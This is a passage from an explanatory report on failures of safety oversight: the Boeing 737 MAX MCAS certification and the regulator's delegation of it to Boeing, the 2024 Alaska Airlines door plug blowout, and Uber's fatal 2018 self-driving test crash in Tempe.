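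Then Boeing found that it also needed MCAS to meet the FAA's stall requirements at low speed. Air flows over the tail with less force at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. On 30 March 2016 the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Aircraft fly slowly just after take-off, when they are close to the ground.

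Boeing later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

### From one bad reading to a dive

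The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not distinguish a high angle of attack from a broken sensor. Comparing the two would at least have allowed it to detect when they disagreed and respond without moving the stabiliser.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of the aircraft. On the next flight the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, realised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

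The next morning's crew could therefore learn from the log that something had gone wrong, but not that the stabiliser had moved unexpectedly or that the switches had stopped it. The sensor again gave a falsely high angle of attack, and MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. The pilots moved the stabiliser back towards its normal position, but the false reading continued, so MCAS activated again. This happened more than 20 times, while the same fault set off other alarms. The pilots could also pull back on the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged panels behind the stabiliser. But a stabiliser that has moved far enough can overpower the elevators, and the crew eventually could not raise the nose.

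On the Ethiopian Airlines flight the left sensor failed shortly after a normal take-off, and MCAS activated four times.

### The pilot as the backup

Boeing expected the pilots to deal with such a fault. This assumption mattered because the FAA's rules grade failures by their consequences, from minor to catastrophic. The worse the grade, the rarer the failure must be, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. An unwanted activation of MCAS would be catastrophic unless pilots corrected it quickly, so both the grade and the case for using one sensor depended on how fast they would react.

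Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In November 2012 Boeing simulated an unwanted activation of MCAS, and according to the committee, the company's own test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in at least six versions of its internal MCAS requirements document between 2015 and 2018. The company told the committee that it had found no record of giving these documents to the FAA, and that no rule required it to do so.

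One test is weak evidence of how quickly airline pilots generally react. Boeing's documents also refer to a "slow reaction time scenario", so the pilot may have been deliberately testing a slow response. Either way, Boeing knew four years before certification that a delay of about ten seconds could destroy the aircraft. That was a good reason to test ordinary crews, with the other alarms sounding, before relying on them to react in time. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing acknowledged that it had never simulated the combination of failures and cockpit warnings that could accompany an unwanted activation.

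Some of the fault lies with the regulator's guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, but the crews in the two accidents did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this assumption to an FAA advisory document. The review recommended that designers remove hazards where they can and rely less on pilots to save the aircraft.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA treated MCAS as a safety-critical system, so it received less scrutiny than it otherwise would have. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, acknowledged in May 2019 that they should have treated it as safety-critical.

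### The cost of simulator training

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA ranks the training for such a move from Level A to Level E, and Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Teal called this a "design objective" of the aircraft.

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million on this one customer. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed display, which pilots could have checked against the measured speed. They rejected it partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

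MCAS threatened the same objective. In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call it. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, an existing feature of the 737. One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

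Boeing denies that this hid anything. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its lawyer said that employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had expressly called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS from regulators, and that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system. They objected that the letter left out the half of the 2013 decision that concerned outsiders. The minutes support the committee on this point, since they give cost and training as the reasons for the wording and do not mention accuracy.

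A few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual. The pilot argued that MCAS worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA group that handled pilot training agreed, without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Records released by the committee show that in January 2017 the same pilot asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the two models.

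Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the removal by saying that the manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and leave out details they cannot use. That principle is reasonable for most software, but Boeing was relying on pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction in a system they had never heard of.

The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours. The following month Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in the approval. In late 2017 the chief technical pilot, who had been talking airlines out of simulator sessions, told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

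Boeing held to this position after the first crash. Its bulletin to pilots in early November 2018 did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency order the next day, although an earlier draft had. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019 Boeing proposed Level A training for MCAS, which only requires pilots to read about the system. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

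### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

For more than 50 years, the FAA has used designees, private individuals who check designs on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed each engineer itself, and each had a contact at the agency, though they often worked for the manufacturer. A former Boeing engineer who served under both the old and new systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

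The Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, delegated to the company instead. Boeing now chose and managed its own unit members, about 1,500 people then known as authorised representatives. Boeing also paid them, and a layer of managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this layer because its experts were receiving too many separate enquiries, but it also made it harder for a worried engineer to call the regulator. Boeing's procedures allowed unit members to contact the FAA's Boeing office only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance.

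That office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom six were senior. So there were more than 60 unit members for each FAA engineer, and the engineers had to certify aircraft as well as supervise the unit. The FAA was supposed to certify new or safety-critical designs itself and delegate the routine ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, these included the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS.

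Several unit members knew things about MCAS that the FAA should have known:

- In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.
- In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's attempts to trim, one raised concerns about repeated activation and about false sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted them. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was no real violation of a requirement.
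- At least four knew about the ten-second simulator result.

The committee found no evidence that the unit members told the FAA about any of this. In most cases their silence broke no rule, because their task was to determine whether a design complied with the regulations, and concerns about a compliant design fell outside that task. In February 2016 one unit member complained of a "crisis in confidence". Some Boeing teams were giving the FAA detailed test plans while others gave it almost nothing, so nobody could be sure that the agency understood what it was accepting.

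The FAA also failed to share what it did know. Its test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the office that supervised Boeing or the group that set training requirements. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA official who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes to MCAS. This resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan described at NASA, where important facts stayed in one part of the organisation, though nobody necessarily meant to hide them.

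### The 2016 survey and the countdown clock

In November 2016, at the busiest stage of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they felt undue pressure and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the first figure in three ways, saying in different places that 39 per cent "perceived" undue pressure, perceived "potential" undue pressure, or said they had "experienced" it. The second version is the mildest and the safest to rely on. The percentages also cover only the people who answered. Employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and frightened ones less likely, so the true share could be higher or lower.

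Even on the mildest reading, the second figure is a serious problem. If more than a quarter of the responding unit members worried about what would happen to them if they reported pressure, Boeing could not take a small number of reports as reassurance. Leverkuhn and Teal both told the committee that they knew of the survey, but both dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue. When the FAA interviewed Boeing's unit members in 2021, 35 per cent voiced concerns that their working environment did not support the unit's authority, according to Richards (2021). The FAA asked about something broader, so comparing the two figures does not show whether pressure had fallen.

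The MAX programme was under visible schedule pressure. Senior managers kept a clock in its conference room that counted down to the first time the factory switched on an aircraft's power and to the first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" but agreed that it also reminded staff of the timetable. The clock is weak evidence by itself, because many well-run projects have one and neither event was an FAA approval. Boeing's spending and pay decisions are stronger evidence. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money, and it considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. After the first flight in 2016, it gave restricted stock options to Teal, who was responsible for approving key design decisions, as thanks for keeping to the schedule. Months before the first crash, a supervisor at the Renton plant warned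 about separate pressure in the factory.

### Other investigators and the case for delegation

The Indonesian investigators spread responsibility more widely than the committee did, listing nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Karmini and Mason, in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, summarised these as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. They quoted the chief investigator as saying that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, wrote that the investigators' account presented Boeing as the catalyst for the events that followed.

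The two accounts are compatible. A better repair or a fuller entry in the maintenance log might have saved the Lion Air flight. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before takeoff, and it crashed in much the same way. Airlines will sometimes fit a bad part or employ a pilot who is slow to diagnose a fault, and certification is supposed to allow for that.

Auditors at the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General put more weight on the rules. Their report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the process had still produced a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. The agency accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations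 and said it had already made substantial progress on reform, according to *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* (Shepardson, 2021).

One of the weaknesses was the rule for modified aircraft. A manufacturer that changes an existing design must show that the changed parts, and the areas they affect, meet current standards, but it can often leave the rest under older ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had applied this rule correctly to the MAX. But the rule did not require anyone to assess how all the changes worked together, so a system could pass every separate check without anyone having examined the whole. Boeing's documents on MCAS were also so fragmented that the reviewers found it hard to judge whether the company had fully shown compliance.

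Most aviation authorities delegate certification work to manufacturers, whose employees know the product better than any government engineer could. The international reviewers wrote that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely enough involved, but they concluded that the FAA had not done so for the MAX. They had also heard reports of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members.

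Defenders of the system can point out that only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018, with more than ten million flights a year. That is strong evidence that American aviation as a whole is safe, but weaker evidence for the ODA, because most of the aircraft in service were designed before it existed. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the ODA, and the FAA grounded both (the 787 in 2013, after battery fires). Two aircraft are too few to prove anything, and the committee accepted that delegation did not cause all of their problems.

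### Error, concealment and conflict of interest

Relying on one sensor, relying on pilots to react quickly, and not repeating the safety analysis after the 2016 redesign were design errors. Honest engineers can make such mistakes even without commercial pressure, and better analysis of the aircraft as a whole might have caught them. Teal's ignorance of the sensor arrangement looks more like poor management than deceit.

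The evidence of concealment is strongest where Boeing employees knew about something wrong or awkward and chose not to disclose it. The clearest case concerns a different feature, an alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft, because the software made it work only with an optional display. Boeing blamed its supplier, although it had tested and approved the software in 2015. It decided to delay the fix until 2020, and a unit member agreed. Boeing kept delivering aircraft and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. The manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but Boeing had to provide it because it was part of the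 approved design.

It is less clear how far Boeing concealed MCAS itself. Boeing told the FAA that the system existed, and some FAA staff knew that Boeing had expanded it. But the people who decided on pilot training did not know about the expansion, and Boeing's requests to remove MCAS from the training documents kept them from asking. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

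The conflict of interest would have existed even if everyone had been honest. Unit members noticed that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, but the colleagues who decided whether these concerns mattered wanted to finish the aircraft. Under the rules of 2016, a unit member who was right about MCAS but lost the argument inside Boeing did not have to tell the FAA. Reporting directly to the FAA might have changed the outcome, although FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

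## Why did quality oversight at Boeing fail again after the reforms?

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing reorganised its engineers and gave employees new ways to report safety problems. In January 2024, less than five years after the second crash, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX during a flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it in place. Many of the reforms concerned how Boeing designed aircraft, and its new safety management system (SMS) had not fully reached the 737 production line. Boeing had also known for years that workers had trouble with the procedure that should have prevented the mistake.

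### What Boeing changed after 2019

In 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety. The company put all its engineers under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive, and opened Speak Up, an internal website for confidential reports. In 2021 it created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer. The ODA unit is now part of that officer's department. In 2022 Boeing gave the unit's members an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser they could consult about problems at work.

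The safety management system (SMS) took longer. When the FAA asked manufacturers about such systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits to its own safety "to be small", according to the FAA's expert panel. In a 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification failures, Boeing promised to introduce one. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020 and Boeing started using it in June 2021, but did not expect to finish extending it to the production line until 2025. No rule required the system, so the FAA had no guidance for overseeing it. None of the FAA inspectors whom accident investigators later interviewed had audited it.

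### How the bolts went missing

On 5 January 2024, a panel the size of a small door flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 beside row 26 as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The escaping air pulled the shirt off a teenager in the row ahead, and eight people had minor injuries. The pilots landed safely.

The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Four bolts stop it from sliding upwards out of its fittings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months before the accident. The plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch on each flight until it came loose.

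The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the error to September 2023, at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Boeing workers found five damaged rivets beside the door plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage, was responsible for replacing them. A Spirit contractor recorded the work as done, but Boeing's inspectors saw that someone had only painted over the rivets. Spirit then argued that the damage was acceptable, and Boeing's inspectors refused again to accept the rivets. The inspectors had done their job well so far, but the aircraft kept moving down the production line with the repair unfinished.

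Workers had to open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing allowed only its door team to do this, and required a *removal record*, an electronic entry that lists the steps for putting the part back and the inspections it then needs. The factory's tracking system contained a note dated 17 September that the record had to be written before any removal, but someone opened the plug the next day without one.

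The only member of the 24-person door team who usually opened plugs was on leave. The four other members the NTSB interviewed had never opened one. On the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without its bolts. A photograph that Boeing employees texted to each other that evening shows three of the four bolt locations, all empty. The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its factory video for only 30 days.

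Inspectors missed the error because there was no removal record to prompt an inspection. On 20 September, a quality inspector signed off the job that included the rivets without looking at the aircraft, after checking that other people had signed for each step. Workers had already fitted a sidewall over the plug.

A more independent inspector would probably not have noticed the missing bolts either. Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that the FAA had withdrawn Boeing's power to approve individual MAX aircraft in 2019, so final approval of this one fell to the government. But anyone inspecting the finished aircraft had the same incomplete records, and the sidewall hid the place where the bolts should have been.

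### Ten years of trouble with one procedure

Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more cases in which workers did not need a record than cases in which they did. The company substantively revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive said that whenever people failed to follow the instructions, Boeing tried to clarify them or add information, and they became more complicated.

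Boeing had repeated warnings about its removal procedure. The procedure came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA between 2018 and 2023, nine of which Boeing reported itself. Internal auditors repeatedly found unauthorised removals. Employees submitted 35 Speak Up reports about the procedure between January 2019 and April 2024, although some of these came after the accident. Boeing issued 12 alerts to staff about it from 2020 to 2023, and the FAA accepted each of the company's corrective actions. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals under its new safety management system, but had not finished it when someone opened the plug three months later.

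People told Boeing about the problem, but Boeing responded mostly by reminding workers to follow instructions that were too hard to use. The reporting channel was therefore not the main obstacle in this case.

The FAA's oversight also failed. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, none involving the removal procedure, although some inspectors knew of its history. The agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see. It had five inspectors assigned to 737 production.

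Meanwhile the workforce had become less experienced. Before the crashes, Boeing built about 52 of the aircraft a month. Output fell to fewer than ten a month at the low point of the pandemic, then rose to between 30 and 38. Boeing hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that close to half the employees had more than ten years' experience a decade earlier, compared with 25 or 30 per cent after the accident. New members of the door team learned by following a colleague, with no list of tasks to master. Boeing never formally assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce.

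The evidence that schedule pressure contributed is much weaker than the evidence for poor training and an unusable procedure. Several production workers told the NTSB that they felt pressure, but most considered it a normal part of the job, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals for raising concerns. The NTSB prepared a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture, but abandoned it after a seven-week strike stopped production, and concluded that it could not assess the culture.

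Missing bolts also seem to have been rare. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s after the accident, and inspections found the bolts in place on every aircraft checked. Boeing's records contained 62 earlier cases of workers opening or removing a plug, all with the proper paperwork, but the records would not show any openings that workers failed to document.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective FAA oversight contributed. In the agency's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the same weaknesses could just as easily have led to other manufacturing errors.

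### What the expert panel found

The FAA's expert panel reported in February 2024, the month after the blowout. It had begun work in March 2023, so most of its evidence came from before the accident. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and its two main unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, some of them addressed to the FAA.

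The report has limits as evidence. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of it. It often refers to "many" or "some" employees without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how common each problem was. Some interviewees also said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

The panel's main conclusion was that senior managers and the rest of the company were disconnected on safety culture. Boeing described safety as its overriding commitment, but the panel asked for evidence and did not find it in documents, surveys or interviews. Boeing's slogan for employees was "Seek, Speak & Listen", and the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking but little to seeking or listening. Most employees preferred to take concerns to their own manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded or resolved these concerns. People who filed formal reports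 did not always hear the outcome.

Managers who decided employees' pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including those from their own staff. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report safety concerns. It recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust.

The panel found that even after the 2021 reorganisation, managers could still retaliate against unit members, particularly through salary and furlough ranking, which helps decide whom the company sends home without pay when work is short. Some unit members said their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its protections for unit members worked, but the company provided none.

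Some of the interference came from the regulator. FAA employees described cases in which their own managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA staff who supervised them, without consulting either group. In those cases, protecting unit members' pay would not have kept their decisions from being overruled.

The panel also criticised Boeing for measuring its SMS training by how many employees had completed the courses, not by whether they could use what they had learned. Boeing had required every employee to take the training each year from 2021, but when NTSB investigators asked 15 production workers and managers, including a few Spirit contractors, what an SMS was, none could explain it. The panel did credit Boeing with making the training more practical each year.

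### How much safety counted in executives' pay

Boeing told shareholders that product safety affected its executives' bonuses. The panel worked out by how much. The annual bonus for 2022 depended on a company score, which came to 116 per cent of the target. Operational performance contributed 15 of those 116 points, and product safety accounted for a third of the 15, or 5 points. Its share of the award was therefore

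5 ÷ 116 ≈ 4.3 per cent.

An executive with a target bonus of $1 million would have received $1.16 million based on the company score, before any adjustment for individual performance. Product safety accounted for $50,000 of that. An executive who cared only about the bonus would have had little reason to delay a profitable delivery for the safety score.

This calculation leaves out some ways safety could affect pay. The board's safety committee also advised on each executive's individual performance, and from 2020 the board could take back bonuses from executives who broke safety rules or negligently supervised someone who did. Executives also had to complete SMS training as part of their long-term awards, although this again measured attendance. In March 2024, after the blowout, Boeing announced that safety and quality would determine 60 per cent of the annual bonus score in its airliner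 division. That is a much stronger incentive if the measures behind it reflect safety and not just efficient production.

### Fines for pressure, and a criminal case without a conviction

In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $1.25 million in two cases. It alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019 employees in two ODA units had reported to managers the FAA had not approved for that role, and that other Boeing managers had put undue pressure on unit members. At least four managers at the South Carolina factory were involved, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). Boeing replied that undue pressure was "inconsistent with our values and will not be tolerated". In 2021 it paid $1.21 million to settle both cases.

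In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing and Spirit. It also found that a Boeing employee from outside the ODA had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Boeing said that it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to the safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025).

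The incident happened at least two years after Boeing had separated the ODA's administration from the business, though one incident does not show how common such pressure was. A new reporting line does not stop people elsewhere in the company from pressuring a unit member. The FAA said it had used its full legal powers, but the total fine was less than 2 per cent of the $200 million that Boeing had stood to lose to Southwest Airlines alone if the MAX had required simulator training.

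The Justice Department had a more powerful threat, prosecution, but did not carry it out. Its January 2021 settlement suspended a fraud charge over the MAX for three years while Boeing improved its compliance programme. The door plug blew out two days before that period ended. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme against fraud, an alleged breach that did not depend on the bolts missing from the door plug. Boeing disputed the finding.

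Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, and to hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he did not think dismissal was in the public interest but that he had no authority to refuse it.

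### What had improved by the end of 2026

In June 2024 Boeing revised the removal procedure and allowed only people with extra training to create removal records. New door team members now have to perform each task ten times under supervision. Under a "move ready" rule, an aircraft stays at its station until workers have finished the critical jobs, unless managers assess the risk and agree a plan. This rule addresses the practice that let the Alaska aircraft move down the line with unrepaired rivets.

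Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the door plug. Extra catches would hold it in place if somebody forgot the bolts, and workers could not fit the sidewall until the catches were engaged. Boeing expected to begin installing the new design in 2026 if the FAA certified it. This is probably the best of the changes for this hazard, because it does not depend on workers remembering a step, being well trained or being willing to speak up.

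Boeing now tracks six indicators of the health of its production system, but none of them would reveal that a manager was pressing a unit member to sign. The indicators are employee proficiency, rework caused by defects that reach final assembly, parts shortages, total rework hours per aircraft, unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory, and defects that get past each inspection. Boeing says they have helped it target its risk assessments. They are sensible early warnings, and unfinished work was part of what went wrong in 2023.

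After the blowout, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, later said that production was taking longer than expected to stabilise, according to CAPA's *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate*.

The FAA was also more closely involved in certifying the remaining versions of the MAX. Before approving the MAX 7 in August 2026, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments (FAA, 2026), the areas in which it had known too little about MCAS. The MAX 10, approved in October, has an improved angle-of-attack system, and airlines must update their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029 (AVweb, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

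Officials outside Boeing saw progress. In June 2025, Homendy said Ortberg had made many safety improvements but Boeing needed to do more (OPB, 2025). That month, the NTSB asked the FAA to convene another independent panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. In July 2026, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that Boeing was "doing much better".

The best evidence of improvement comes from an FAA comparison of its own inspectors with Boeing's. From September 2025, the two groups issued airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA found that both had reported comparable quality problems, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates again. The result suggests that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the FAA's. But Boeing's inspectors knew they were being compared, and they may find it harder to be as strict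 when a delivery is late and the FAA is no longer issuing certificates every other week.

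## What went wrong at self-driving car companies that set their own safety rules?

In 2018, a company could test self-driving cars on American roads without the kind of federal approval that Boeing needed from the FAA before it could sell an airliner. Arizona did not even require an application. Each company decided for itself how much risk its tests could impose on other people.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when the division that ran it had no safety department. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had safety staff when one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, but the people who briefed its regulators did not volunteer that the dragging had happened.

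### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her in the 5.6 seconds before impact.

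| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

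The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as something standing still. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians did this, because the company trained its test drivers to watch for them.

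When the software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path, the car did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The pause gave the human operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

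A rough calculation suggests what this design cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at once at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph. The real gain would have been smaller, because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

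The Volvo came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that the emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### One operator and no safety department

Each of these decisions had a technical reason, but together they left the operator as the only real protection. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

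Uber had made such distraction more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said a new tablet had simplified the recording and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise was still using two people per car. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator had driven the route 73 times without a crash.

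Cameras inside the cars could have revealed the problem. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people. It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, although automotive standards already called for independent review of safety work. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, acted as safety manager and so was supposed to both run the test cars and judge whether they should be running.

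Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber executives and lawyers to warn that the test cars were routinely in accidents, according to a December 2018 report in The Information. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and wanted a much smaller fleet with two people in every car. Five days is too short a time to conclude that Uber would have ignored the email, but a company with a working safety function would probably have been tracking the damage before Miller wrote.

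### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It started again in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber's engineers removed the one-second pause, and the company reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. They also moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. False alarms and radar interference had seemed to justify removing protections, but Uber solved both problems within nine months once it had a strong reason to. The new software also avoided the collision in Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, but this was a weak test because the engineers knew exactly what the software had to detect.

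Uber also created a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars, and it let any employee ask for testing to stop. It expected a full safety management system (SMS) to take four or five years, but it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020, before that time was up.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator, who had little influence over how the company ran its tests, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

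### What Cruise knew, and what it told regulators

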